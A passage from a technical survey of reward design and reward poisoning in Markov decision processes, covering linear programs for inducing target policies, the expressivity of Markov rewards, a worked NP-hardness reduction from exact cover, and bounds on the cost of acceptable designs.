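Solving the problem efficiently depends on the transition probabilities staying fixed. Rakhsha and colleagues also allow the attacker to change them, which makes the occupancies unknowns too. The constraints then contain products of occupancies and rewards, so the problem is no longer convex in general. It becomes convex again if the attacker cannot change the rewards and transitions for the target policy's actions.

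### Paying the agent to follow the target

Security researchers usually measure the size of the change, but a designer who pays for good behaviour cares about the bill. Zhang and colleagues give a linear program for an agent whose rewards the designer knows, and extend their methods to targets that specify only part of a policy. An earlier paper by Zhang and Parkes spells out the program for non-negative incentives $\Delta(s)$ that depend only on the state:

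$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Delta\ge 0}\quad & V_\Delta(\text{start})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_\Delta(\text{start})\le D_{\max}\\
& (P_{\pi_\dagger}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_\dagger})^{-1}(\bar R+\Delta)\ \ge\ \varepsilon \quad\text{for every alternative action } a
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V_\Delta(\text{start})$ is the discounted total of incentives the agent collects by following the target from the start state, and $D_{\max}$ is the spending limit. The matrices $P_{\pi_\dagger}$ and $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities under the target and under action $a$. The inverse matrix turns rewards into the values of following the target. Multiplying these values by the difference between the transition matrices gives how much the expected value of the next state under the target's action exceeds that under $a$. Immediate rewards cancel because in this model they depend only on the state. The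 last constraint therefore requires a margin in Q-values, up to a factor of $\gamma$.

The named policy determines how often the agent will collect each incentive, so the expected payment is a sum of the incentives weighted by those frequencies. A budget on actual payments is therefore no harder to handle here than a budget on bonuses offered.

Because the program requires the margin even in states that the target policy never visits, it can rule out designs that would have worked. If the program has no solution, no incentives within the limit can satisfy the margin in every state.

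For processes shaped like a tree, where each state has only one predecessor, the designer does not even need a linear program. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the smallest bonus for making the agent take action $a$ in state $s$ is the value the agent gives up by taking it:

$$b(s,a)=Q^{\pi^A}(s,\pi^A(s))-Q^{\pi^A}(s,a),$$

where $\pi^A$ is the agent's optimal policy without bonuses. Because a minimal bonus compensates the agent for its loss and no more, the bonuses further down the tree do not affect the calculation. In the running example, the formula gives 1.1 for *safe*, the bonus that produces a tie.

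The same formula also makes a policy optimal in processes that are not trees, but the total may no longer be the smallest possible. Suppose the agent lands at random in one of ten states. In each, the wanted action leads to state $u$, which the alternatives avoid, and its return is 1 lower than that of the best alternative. The formula gives ten bonuses of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single bonus of about 1.11 in $u$ is enough, because it makes up for the loss in all ten states. A linear program finds such reductions automatically.

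Naming the policy also makes the problem easier for some imperfect planners. *Transforming Policy via Reward Advancement* (Wu, Li and Luo, 2019) considers an agent that chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so it prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The target probabilities determine the Q-values up to a constant in each state, and an explicit formula gives every reward change that produces them. In one of the paper's examples, the agent picks each of two equally good actions half the time. Lowering the reward of one action by 1 changes the split to 73% and 27%. A designer who can only add rewards can instead raise the reward of the other action by 1, in which case the expected added reward is 0.73. The agent never follows a deterministic policy exactly, because a probability of zero would require an infinite penalty.

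### Several acceptable policies, listed one by one

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the designer wants the agent to regard several policies as equally good. There is no original reward function, so there is no penalty for changing one. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and a suitable reward function must make all of them optimal and every unlisted policy strictly worse.

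A linear program finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time or shows that none exists. The method first computes the discounted visits of every listed policy and of the "fringe", the unlisted policies that differ from a listed one in a single action. It then maximizes $\varepsilon$ while requiring that all listed policies score equally and beat every fringe policy by at least $\varepsilon$. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the reward function works.

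Comparing with the fringe is enough for a reason similar to why comparing with neighbours is enough in Rakhsha and colleagues' work. If some distant unlisted policy were also optimal, a listed policy could be turned into it one action at a time, in a suitable order, without ever lowering the score. The first unlisted policy along the way would belong to the fringe and tie with the listed ones.

The result does not make admissible policy teaching easy. The running time is polynomial in the length of the list, but two permitted actions in each of 20 states already give over a million policies. The task is also different, because Abel and colleagues require every listed policy to be optimal, whereas a designer who accepts any admissible policy must find the one that can be induced at the lowest cost.

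Some lists of acceptable policies have no suitable reward function. Suppose the agent visits two states under every policy, can take action 1 or 2 in each, and should take action 1 in exactly one of them. The acceptable policies are then (1, 2) and (2, 1). If both are optimal, both actions must have the highest Q-value in both states, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) are optimal as well. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) repeats the example as a case where a single scalar reward is not enough. A similar problem arises on a grid if the agent may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. All four moves would have to be equally good in every cell, so the reward could not discourage turning.

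Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, which some additional lists can meet. The listed policies may differ in score, provided that each beats every unlisted one. For example, suppose (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) are acceptable. Any reward function that makes all three optimal also makes (2, 2) optimal, but one that gives action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in both states puts (2, 2) last.

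These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each setting of small processes, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found lists that no reward function could express. The share of lists that could be expressed fell as the policies on a list became less alike. The experiment is too small to show how often the problem would occur in practice, but the trend fits the argument above, since policies that differ in more states create more unwanted combinations.

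Efficient computation also requires rewards that can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant of their problem in which rewards must come from a finite set is NP-hard. A designer restricted to such a set may therefore face a hard problem even when the target policy is fixed.

### Rewards that must stay within a restricted class

The programs so far let the designer set the reward of each state-action pair separately. In very large processes, rewards often depend on a limited number of features. A linear MDP describes each pair by a $d$-dimensional vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in that vector. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, so changing the parameters $\theta_h$ changes the rewards of many pairs at once.

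*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact condition for when an attacker can cheaply induce a named policy in such a process. The agent here is a learner that plays $T$ episodes, and "cheaply" means that the total alteration to its rewards grows more slowly than $T$. The condition comes from a convex quadratic program that looks for new parameters $\theta_h^\dagger$ and the largest gap $\varepsilon^*$ such that

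- the target's action beats every alternative by at least $\varepsilon^*$ in Q-value, in all the states and steps that the target visits;
- the rewards for the target's own actions in those states stay the same;
- the new parameters stay within a fixed size limit, $\lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d$.

The attacker can induce the target at sublinear cost if and only if the gap $\varepsilon^*$ is positive. When it is positive, a learner whose average loss against the best policy tends to zero must eventually follow the target in almost all episodes, and the attacker incurs no cost in those episodes. When $\varepsilon^*$ is zero or negative, no permitted parameters make the target strictly best while leaving its own rewards unchanged, and the proof gives a standard learning algorithm that no attack of sublinear cost can steer to the target.

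Requiring the reward to depend on given features can prevent the designer from making the target policy the unique best choice, even in a one-step problem. Suppose a driver chooses a speed of 30, 50 or 70, the target is 50, and the reward must be a constant plus a multiple of the speed. A positive multiple makes 70 the best choice, a negative one makes 30 the best, and a multiple of zero leaves all three tied, so $\varepsilon^*$ is zero. If the designer could set the three rewards independently, inducing a speed of 50 would be trivial.

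An ordinary finite MDP is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The features then don't restrict which rewards the designer can set, but limits on the size of the rewards can still make the gap nonpositive. In the running example, *safe* is worth 0.9 with its rewards unchanged. If the limits kept the reward for *risky* at 1 or more, the gap would be at most −0.1. A designer could still induce *safe* by adding a bonus in every episode, but the total bonus would grow in proportion to the number of episodes. A nonpositive gap therefore rules out steering a learner with a total bonus that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it doesn't rule out every reward design for an agent that plans.

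The sign of the gap usually predicted whether an attack would succeed in tests on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a pendulum and a car in a valley. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases with a positive gap and failed in 88% to 95% of the others, depending on the task and the measure of success. The theorem covers these approximations but not the original tasks, whose dynamics are not linear in this sense.

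The paper extends the test to targets with several permitted actions per state, but only if all the permitted policies visit the same states. Otherwise, rewards designed around one policy may lead the learner to another that enters states where the attacker cannot create a gap. The attacker then has to solve a separate program for each candidate policy, and although each program is easy, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of states.

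## Why choosing among acceptable policies is hard

Solving a separate program for every admissible policy can take exponential time. Banihashem and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the designer's problem, even if the designer accepts a cost many times the minimum.

### The theorem

The result already holds when the weight $\lambda$ on the original score is zero, so that only the cost matters.

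For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell apart instances whose optimal cost is at most $\xi$ and instances whose optimal cost is above

$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

This remains true for any fixed margin $\varepsilon>0$ and any fixed discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a vanishing margin or on an agent that looks extremely far ahead. The general problem with a weight $\lambda$ is at least as hard, because it contains this one as a special case.

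The factor is $|S||A|$ raised to the power $(1-p)/2$, which can be anything below one half. For 10,000 state-action pairs, the factor is 10 at $p=0.5$ and about 63 at $p=0.1$, and it approaches 100 as $p$ goes to zero. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of 2, of 1,000 or of the logarithm of the input size, because the factor eventually exceeds each of them as $|S||A|$ grows.

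### Turning a covering problem into rewards

The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete. Given $3k$ elements and a collection of $L$ sets with three elements each, the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of the sets together contain every element. No element can appear twice in such a choice, since $k$ sets have only $3k$ places.

Banihashem and colleagues translate such a collection into an MDP in which choosing a set means raising a reward. From the start state, chance sends the agent to one of $m$ states with equal probability. These are element states and a checking state, both of which can lead to set states:

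- An element state has a forbidden action with a reward of 0 and no later reward. For each set that contains the element, it also has a permitted action, which has a reward of $x$ and leads to the state for that set.
- A set state has a single action, whose reward $w_j$ is originally 0.
- The checking state has a forbidden action with a reward of 0, which leads to a set state chosen at random from all $L$. Its permitted action has a reward of $y$ and no later reward.

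The agent then enters a final state and stays there, so every policy collects the same rewards from that point on.

The agent reaches each element state, and the checking state, with probability $1/m$ one step after the start. The occupancy is therefore $(1-\gamma)\gamma/m$ under every policy. To keep forbidden actions out of $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)$, the best permitted action in each of these states must lead the forbidden one in Q-value by at least

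$$g=\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}.$$

The two immediate rewards are

$$x=\frac{m}{\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\delta\Bigr)-\gamma,\qquad y=\frac{m}{\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\delta\Bigr)+\gamma\,\frac{k}{L},\qquad \delta=\frac{\gamma^2}{8mL}.$$

These look less arbitrary once we substitute $\delta$, which gives $x=g+\gamma/(8L)-\gamma$ and $y=g+\gamma/(8L)+\gamma k/L$. In an element state, a permitted action is worth $x+\gamma w_j$ and the forbidden one is worth 0. The required gap exists if some set containing the element has

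$$w_j\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{8L}.$$

In the checking state, the forbidden action is worth $\gamma/L$ times the sum of all set rewards, so the gap exists if

$$\sum_j w_j\ \le\ k+\frac18.$$

The element states thus require that, for every element, at least one set containing it has a reward of almost 1, while the checking state limits the total to little more than $k$. Suppose for now that the designer can change only the set rewards and can't make them negative. Then the designer can raise the rewards of at most $k$ sets to almost 1, and these sets satisfy all the element states only if they form an exact cover.

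### Six elements by hand

Suppose there are six elements and three sets, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.05. There are six element states and one checking state, so $m=7$. The required gap is $g=3.889$, and the immediate rewards are $x=3.026$ and $y=4.526$.

Suppose the sets are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}. Then {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} form an exact cover. The sets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {2,5,6} contain no exact cover. Element 1 occurs only in the first set, element 4 only in the second and element 6 only in the third, so any cover needs all three, and they overlap.

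| Sets | Set rewards raised to 1 | Smallest gap in an element state | Gap in the checking state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either collection | None | 3.026 | 4.526 |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {2,3,4} | {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 3.926 | 3.926 |
| {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {2,5,6} | Any two | 3.026 | 3.926 |
| {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {2,5,6} | All three | 3.926 | 3.626 |

Only the design for the exact cover has gaps of at least 3.889 everywhere. It raises two rewards by 1, so the optimal cost for that collection is at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The optimal cost is slightly lower, because raising each of the two rewards by $23/24$ would be enough.

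The other collection still has feasible designs, because the designer can change any reward. After raising all three set rewards, the designer can raise $y$ by 0.2625 to restore the gap in the checking state, for a total cost of $\sqrt{3+0.2625^2}\approx1.75$. The difference between 1.41 and 1.75 is far too small to prove the theorem.

### Copies turn a small difference into a large one

To widen the difference, the reduction makes $N$ copies of every element state, the checking state, and the unrewarded states that follow them, but doesn't copy the set states. The number $m$ becomes $(3k+1)N$, and $x$ and $y$ change accordingly, but the conditions on the set rewards stay the same.

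Raising a set reward now helps all the copies at once, so an exact cover still gives a design with a cost of at most $\sqrt k$. But the designer has to repeat any correction to $y$ in every copy of the checking state. In the example without an exact cover, the cost of the design with the raised $y$ grows to 26 with 10,000 copies and to 262 with a million.

Could some other design avoid this growth? The proof considers two cases, depending on the sum of the set rewards.

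If the sum is at least $k+\tfrac12$, the forbidden action in the checking state is too attractive to the agent, so the designer has to shift the difference in value between the two actions by at least $3\gamma/(8L)$ in every copy.

In the proof, if the sum is below $k+\tfrac12$, then at most $k$ sets have a reward of $(k+\tfrac12)/(k+1)$ or more. If there is no exact cover, these sets miss some element. Every set containing that element has a smaller reward, so the element's permitted actions fall short by at least $\gamma/(8L)$. This bound uses $L\ge k$, which can be assumed because fewer than $k$ sets can never form an exact cover. The designer again has to make up the shortfall in every copy.

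In the example, the shortfall is at least 0.1125 in both cases. Each comparison depends on three copied rewards: those of the permitted and forbidden actions, and one in an unrewarded state that follows. The smallest correction spread over all three has size 0.067 in a single copy, so $N$ copies require a change of size at least $0.067\sqrt N$. With a million copies, the minimum change is at least 67 without an exact cover and at most 1.41 with one.

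For the general result, Banihashem and colleagues set $\xi=\sqrt k$ and make

$$N=\Bigl\lceil 3k\,\varphi^{1-p}\Bigl(\frac{9L}{\gamma}\Bigr)^2\Bigr\rceil$$

copies, where $\varphi$ is an upper bound on $|S||A|$. The squared changes in each copy add up to at least $\tfrac13(\gamma/8L)^2$. Multiplying by $N$ and taking the square root gives a cost above $\sqrt k\cdot\sqrt{\varphi^{1-p}}$, which is at least the factor in the theorem times $\xi$. For a fixed $p$, the number of copies is polynomial in the size of the covering problem, as a reduction requires.

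The square root in the theorem comes from the Euclidean distance. If the cost were the sum of absolute changes, the cost of $N$ equal corrections would be $N$ times that of one, and the same construction would give a larger factor.

### A missing case in the proof

The step that limits the number of highly rewarded sets to $k$ is valid only if no set has a negative reward. But the designer can lower rewards, and the published proof does not account for this.

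The problem appears when the set {1,2,4} is added to the collection {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {2,5,6}. There is still no exact cover, but the designer can raise the rewards for the first three sets to 1 and lower the reward for {1,2,4} to −1. Every element then belongs to a set with a reward of 1, and the rewards sum to 2, within the limit of 2.125. This design works at a cost of 2, however many copies there are.

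The theorem still holds, because a small addition to the construction fixes the gap in the proof. For each set, we add a guard state and copy it $N$ times. Its permitted action has an immediate reward of $g+\gamma/(8L)$ and leads to the set state, while its forbidden action earns nothing. If the designer lowers the set reward below $-1/(8L)$, the permitted action's advantage over the forbidden one falls below $g$, and the designer has to correct this in all $N$ copies. We also have to recalculate $g$, since $m$ now includes the guard states.

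Without such corrections, a cover by $k+1$ or more sets now has a total reward of at least

$$(k+1)\Bigl(1-\frac1{8L}\Bigr)-\frac{L-k-1}{8L}=k+\frac78,$$

which exceeds the checking state's limit of $k+\tfrac18$. The copying argument then works as before with slightly different constants. An exact cover still costs at most $\sqrt k$, because its design lowers nothing.

If the designer can only raise rewards, the original proof is complete without guard states. The hardness result therefore also holds in this case, as long as the cost is still the Euclidean distance.

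### Committing to one policy does not help

The theorem allows several admissible policies to remain within the agent's margin. One might suspect that this looseness causes the difficulty, and that the problem would be easier if the designer had to select one admissible policy and make it the clear winner. Banihashem and colleagues study this version as a surrogate problem, meaning a replacement that is easier to analyse:

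$$\min_{\pi\ \text{admissible},\,R}\ \lVert\bar R-R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R},$$

where every policy in $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)$ must take the same actions as $\pi$ in the states that $\pi$ visits. They prove that it is NP-hard to approximate within the same factor.

The earlier design doesn't work here unchanged. In the example with an exact cover, element 4 belongs to both {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}. After the designer raises the reward for {4,5,6} to 1, switching to {2,3,4} lowers the agent's Q-value by only 0.9. This small gap was harmless before because both actions are permitted, but now the chosen action's Q-value must exceed the other's by 3.889.

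The proof solves this by rescaling. It takes the original construction for a margin of $\varepsilon/\eta$ and multiplies all its rewards by

$$\eta=\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{\gamma^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Scores are linear in rewards, so the margin becomes $\varepsilon$ again. Each chosen set now has reward $\eta$ instead of 1, and $\gamma\eta$ is exactly the required gap $g$. In the example, $\eta$ is 4.32. The permitted action that leads to {4,5,6} is worth 4.051 and the one that leads to {2,3,4} is worth 0.162, a difference of 3.889.

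An exact cover is important here because each element belongs to only one chosen set. If two chosen sets contained the same element, the agent would be indifferent between them in that element's state, and neither action would be better by the margin. When there is no exact cover, the lower bound still carries over, because any design that makes a single admissible policy clearly the best also keeps every inadmissible policy outside the margin. The guard states don't interfere with the rescaling, since each has only one permitted action.

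### Why naming the policy removes the difficulty

These same instances are easy when the policy is given. The policy specifies which set each element state leads to, so each condition involves one known set reward and is linear. The convex program for a single policy gives the exact minimum here, because all policies have the same occupancy in the element states and in the checking state, so converting the score margin into Q-value gaps loses nothing. However, writing down a policy for which this minimum is small requires already knowing an exact cover.

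Without a named policy, the acceptable designs no longer form a convex set. Element 4 in the example needs a reward of nearly 1 on {4,5,6} or on {2,3,4}. The designer can meet this requirement by raising either reward to 1, but averaging the two designs gives each set a reward of 0.5, which is not enough. Each choice of sets has its own convex region of designs, and the designer has to find the region that comes closest to the original rewards. Elements 2, 3 and 4 each belong to two sets, so even this small example has eight combinations.

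The same contrast exists in linear programming generally. Inverse linear programming means adjusting a linear program's parameters so that its optimal solution has certain properties. The agent's planning problem can be written as a linear program with one variable per state-action pair, equal to the discounted frequency with which the agent takes that action in that state. The rewards are the coefficients of the objective, so designing them is an inverse linear program. Forbidding an action in a state means requiring the corresponding variable to be zero.

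*On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025) studies whether suitable adjustments exist. If only the objective can change and the target is one complete solution, this can be decided in polynomial time. The same is true for an explicit list of targets, since each can be tested in turn. But the problem becomes NP-complete if the target only requires a single variable to be zero.

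The proof shows how such a weak requirement can force a hard choice. It uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. The $i$th variable has an adjustable parameter $x_i$ between 0 and 1. In the linear program, the decision-maker can take an outside option worth $n-\tfrac14$ or make $n$ separate choices, the $i$th worth the larger of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$. The only requirement is that the decision-maker not take the outside option.

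The separate choices must be worth at least $n-\tfrac14$ in total, so every $x_i$ must be at most $\tfrac14$ or at least $\tfrac34$. With three variables, for example, choices worth 0.5, 1 and 1 total 2.5, which is less than the outside option's 2.75. Ruling out the outside option therefore forces every continuous parameter to be close to "false" or "true". Linear restrictions on the parameters then ensure that the corresponding truth values satisfy the conditions of the 3-SAT problem.

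This result depends on restrictions that link the parameters, so it doesn't imply the theorem about reward design. A designer who can set every reward freely can always induce an admissible policy if one exists, but doing so at low cost is hard. In both proofs, the difficulty arises because the target leaves open which of many combinations will be optimal. *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that many well-known combinatorial problems become NP-hard when every optimal solution has to avoid certain elements, even with simple measures of cost.

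### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the ratio between a design's cost and the minimum cost. It does not exclude additive guarantees, which limit the difference between the two, and Banihashem and colleagues prove some. Both results can hold because the hard instances have enormous rewards and tiny occupancies. For six elements, three sets, $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, the published construction needs about 3.3 billion copies. With a margin of 0.05, the rewards $x$ and $y$ are then nearly 13 billion, while an exact cover requires changing only two rewards by 1. An additive error tiny compared with $x$ and $y$ could therefore still be millions of times the optimal cost.

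A smaller $p$ makes the factor stronger but the instances even larger. In the same example, the bound $\varphi$ on the number of state-action pairs is about $4\times10^{11}$ at $p=0.5$ and about $7\times10^{57}$ at $p=0.1$. The construction is still polynomial for each fixed $p$, so the proof is valid, but nobody will encounter the instances it produces in practice. The proof also provides little information about typical instances. If the number of states is moderate, occupancies are not too small and later rewards are not shared in elaborate ways, a designer may find a near-optimal design without much trouble.

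The reduction depends on actions that lead several element states to the same set state, so that one reward influences many decisions. If instead the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, later rewards cannot favour one action over another, so the designer can treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues show that an optimal design can then be computed efficiently.

Exact methods that take exponential time may still be fast enough on small problems. If the designer permits two actions in each of ten states and only one everywhere else, there are at most 1,024 combinations. Solving the single-policy program for each of them gives the best design for the surrogate problem, apart from any error in converting the margin. Buchheim and Duer have a comparable result for linear programs in which all constraints are equations and all variables are non-negative. If the target fixes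 all but $r$ variables, it is enough to check $2^r$ cases, each of which takes polynomial time. The number of choices the designer leaves open matters much more than the size of the whole process, so a designer who can settle most of them in advance may still be able to compute an exact answer.

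## Bounds on the cost of an acceptable design

A designer who cannot find the lowest-cost acceptable design can still estimate its cost. Banihashem and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the cost in the surrogate problem, where the designer picks one admissible policy and makes it the best by a clear margin. For each upper bound, they also give a design whose cost is within it.

All the upper limits contain the same additive term, which we will call $E$:

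$$E=\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

$E$ limits how much the margin can add to the cost. As before, $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive occupancy. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\mu_{\min}=0.01$, a margin of 0.001 in score gives $E=1$, and a margin of 0.05 gives $E=50$.

### What the designer loses by committing to one policy

A design that satisfies the surrogate's constraints also satisfies those of the original problem. Under such a design, every policy within the agent's margin takes the same actions as the chosen policy in the states the chosen policy visits. Each of these policies therefore visits the same states, takes only permitted actions there and has the same original score.

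The surrogate can have a higher cost than the original problem, though. Suppose there is a single state with a forbidden action worth 2 and two permitted actions worth 3 each, and the margin is 1. If the designer cares only about cost, the original problem has an optimal cost of zero, because the forbidden action already falls short by the full margin. In the surrogate, the designer must also separate the two permitted actions. The minimum cost is 0.71, achieved by raising one to 3.5 and lowering the other to 2.5. Since no multiple of zero reaches 0.71, any general guarantee has to be additive.

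Let $\hat R_1$ be the best design for the original problem, $\hat R_2$ the best design for the surrogate, and $l(R)$ the original objective, which is the cost minus $\lambda$ times the worst original score within the margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove that

$$l(\hat R_1)\ \le\ l(\hat R_2)\ \le\ l(\hat R_1)+E.$$

In the example, $E$ is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so the actual loss of 0.71 is well within the limit.

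The proof turns the best original design into a design for the surrogate. Let $\pi_1$ be an optimal policy under $\hat R_1$; this policy must be admissible. As in the proof for a named policy, we subtract the required lead, here $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$, from the rewards of the actions that $\pi_1$ does not take in the states it visits. This leaves the score of $\pi_1$ unchanged.

If a policy $\pi$ takes a different action from $\pi_1$ in some state that $\pi_1$ visits, then $\pi$ must itself reach at least one such state, since otherwise the two policies would visit the same states and take the same actions in them. The occupancy of $\pi$ in that state is at least $\mu_{\min}$, so the change in reward lowers its score by at least $\mu_{\min}\cdot\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}=\varepsilon$. Since $\pi$ scored no more than $\pi_1$ before the change, it now scores at least $\varepsilon$ less than $\pi_1$.

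The subtraction lowers fewer than $|S||A|$ rewards by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$ each, so it adds at most $E$ to the distance. The original score of $\pi_1$ is at least as good as the worst one the designer had to plan for under $\hat R_1$. The new design's objective value is therefore at most $l(\hat R_1)+E$, and the surrogate's optimal value is no larger.

### When actions do not affect what comes next

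If all actions in each state have the same transition probabilities, the designer can treat each state separately, and we can write down the surrogate's exact solution. Every policy gives state $s$ the same occupancy $\mu(s)$, so the required lead in immediate reward is $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$.

Let $a^*$ be the permitted action with the highest original reward in $s$. The best design depends on a threshold $x_s$, the unique solution of

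$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[\bar R(s,a)-x_s\bigr]^+ \;=\; x_s-\bar R(s,a^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)},$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. In every state with positive occupancy, the designer sets the reward of $a^*$ to $x_s+\varepsilon/\mu(s)$ and lowers every other reward above $x_s$ to $x_s$. The remaining rewards stay the same.

For example, suppose a state has a forbidden action worth 5 and permitted actions worth 3 and 1, and the required lead is 1. If the threshold $x$ lies between 1 and 5, only the forbidden action contributes to the left side, and the equation becomes $5-x=x-3+1$, so $x=3.5$. The forbidden action drops from 5 to 3.5, the better permitted action rises from 3 to 4.5, and the other permitted action stays at 1. The cost is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}\approx2.12$.

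The equation makes the total reduction in rewards equal the total increase. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a state does not change which action is best, so shifting their average would be unnecessary. The designer also has no reason to lower a competing action's reward further than needed to create the required lead, so all the lowered rewards end at the same level.

We now show that $a^*$ is the right action to induce. Suppose a design makes another permitted action the winner. If we swap that action's designed reward with that of $a^*$, then $a^*$ wins by the same lead. The swap cannot increase the distance, because it gives the higher designed reward to the action with the higher original reward. In the example, making the action worth 1 the winner would have a cost of 3.56. Since $a^*$ is also the permitted action with the highest original reward, the same policy is best for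 every value of $\lambda$.

If the state above had a tenth of the occupancy, the required lead would be 10 and the threshold −0.33. The designer would set the rewards to 9.67 for the target action and −0.33 for each of the other two, at a cost of 8.64. The original problem with $\lambda=0$ doesn't require a lead over the other permitted action, so its solution comes from the same equation with only forbidden actions in the sum, and costs 8.49. When $\lambda$ is positive, the original problem is more complicated, because small losses in several states may together fit within the margin. Banihashem and colleagues describe both problems as efficiently solvable in this class, but they give a formula and proof only for the surrogate.

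### Limits for general processes

When actions do affect transitions, no such formula is available, and the aim becomes to bound the surrogate's optimal value. The objective itself is awkward for this, because subtracting $\lambda$ times the score can make it zero or negative. Banihashem and colleagues therefore measure the score from the best that the agent could achieve under the original rewards without restrictions. With $\pi^*$ as the unrestricted optimal policy and $(\pi_2,\hat R_2)$ as the surrogate's solution, the relative value is

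$$\Phi=\lVert\bar R-\hat R_2\rVert_2+\lambda\bigl(\rho^{\pi^*,\bar R}-\rho^{\pi_2,\bar R}\bigr).$$

This adds a constant to the surrogate's objective, so the same design remains optimal, and neither part can be negative.

The limits depend on how far admissible policies fall short of $\pi^*$, and there are two ways to measure this. The score gap is the loss in score of the best admissible policy:

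$$\Delta_\rho=\min_{\pi\ \text{admissible}}\bigl(\rho^{\pi^*,\bar R}-\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\bigr).$$

The Q-value gap looks at single decisions. For each admissible policy, find the visited state where its action has the largest loss in Q-value relative to the optimal action, and then choose the policy for which this largest loss is smallest:

$$\Delta_Q=\min_{\pi\ \text{admissible}}\ \max_{s:\,\mu^\pi(s)>0}\bigl(Q^{\pi^*,\bar R}(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^{\pi^*,\bar R}(s,\pi(s))\bigr).$$

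Each gap gives a lower and an upper limit on $\Phi$:

| Measure | Lower limit on $\Phi$ | Upper limit on $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | $\bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\bigr)\Delta_\rho$ | $\bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\bigr)\Delta_\rho+E$ |
| Q-value gap | $\bigl(\lambda\mu_{\min}+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\bigr)\Delta_Q$ | $\bigl(\lambda+\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}\bigr)\Delta_Q+E$ |

Suppose *risky* is forbidden in the choice between *risky* and *safe*, the discount factor is 0.9, and the margin is 0.05. The score gap is 0.11 and the Q-value gap is 1.1. There are three states and at most two actions, and $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.09, so $E$ is 1.36. The minimum cost of an acceptable design is 0.84.

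| | True $\Phi$ | Limits from the score gap | Limits from the Q-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0.84 | 0.006 to 2.58 | 0.055 to 3.27 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.95 | 0.12 to 2.69 | 0.15 to 4.37 |

The bounds are far apart even in this tiny process. About half of the first upper bound at $\lambda=0$ comes from $E$, which allows for the worst case in every state-action pair, even though the process has only one alternative action.

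### Where the upper limits come from

Both upper bounds come from the same design, which starts from an admissible policy $\pi$. In each state $s$ that $\pi$ visits, let $\delta(s)$ be the loss in Q-value from taking $\pi$'s action instead of the optimal one. The design raises the reward of $\pi$'s action by $\delta(s)$ and lowers the reward of each alternative by the gap that the margin requires.

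The increase is the compensating bonus from Ben-Porat and colleagues' formula. It leaves the value of every state unchanged, so changes in one state don't affect comparisons in another. In the example, the designer raises *safe* by 1.1 and lowers *risky* by 0.5, at a cost of 1.21.

The reductions contribute at most $E$ to the cost. The increases contribute the Euclidean norm of $\delta$, which we can bound in two ways. The score loss of $\pi$ is the sum of $\mu^\pi(s)\,\delta(s)$ over the visited states, by the identity for the difference between two policies. Each occupancy is at least $\mu_{\min}$, so the sum of the $\delta(s)$ is at most the score loss divided by $\mu_{\min}$, and the norm is at most that sum. Taking $\pi$ to be the best admissible policy gives the first upper bound.

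Alternatively, there are at most $|S|$ entries, each no larger than the policy's worst loss in Q-value, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{|S|}$ times that loss. The score loss is an occupancy-weighted average of the same entries, so it is also at most the worst loss. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst loss gives the second upper limit.

### Where the lower limits come from

The lower bounds use a technique from *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019). As in the lower bound for a named policy, closing a gap of $\Delta$ between two Q-values requires changing some reward by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$. In every state that the induced policy visits, the new rewards must give its action a Q-value at least as high as that of the originally best action. The Euclidean cost is at least as large as the largest single reward change, so the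 same bound applies to the cost.

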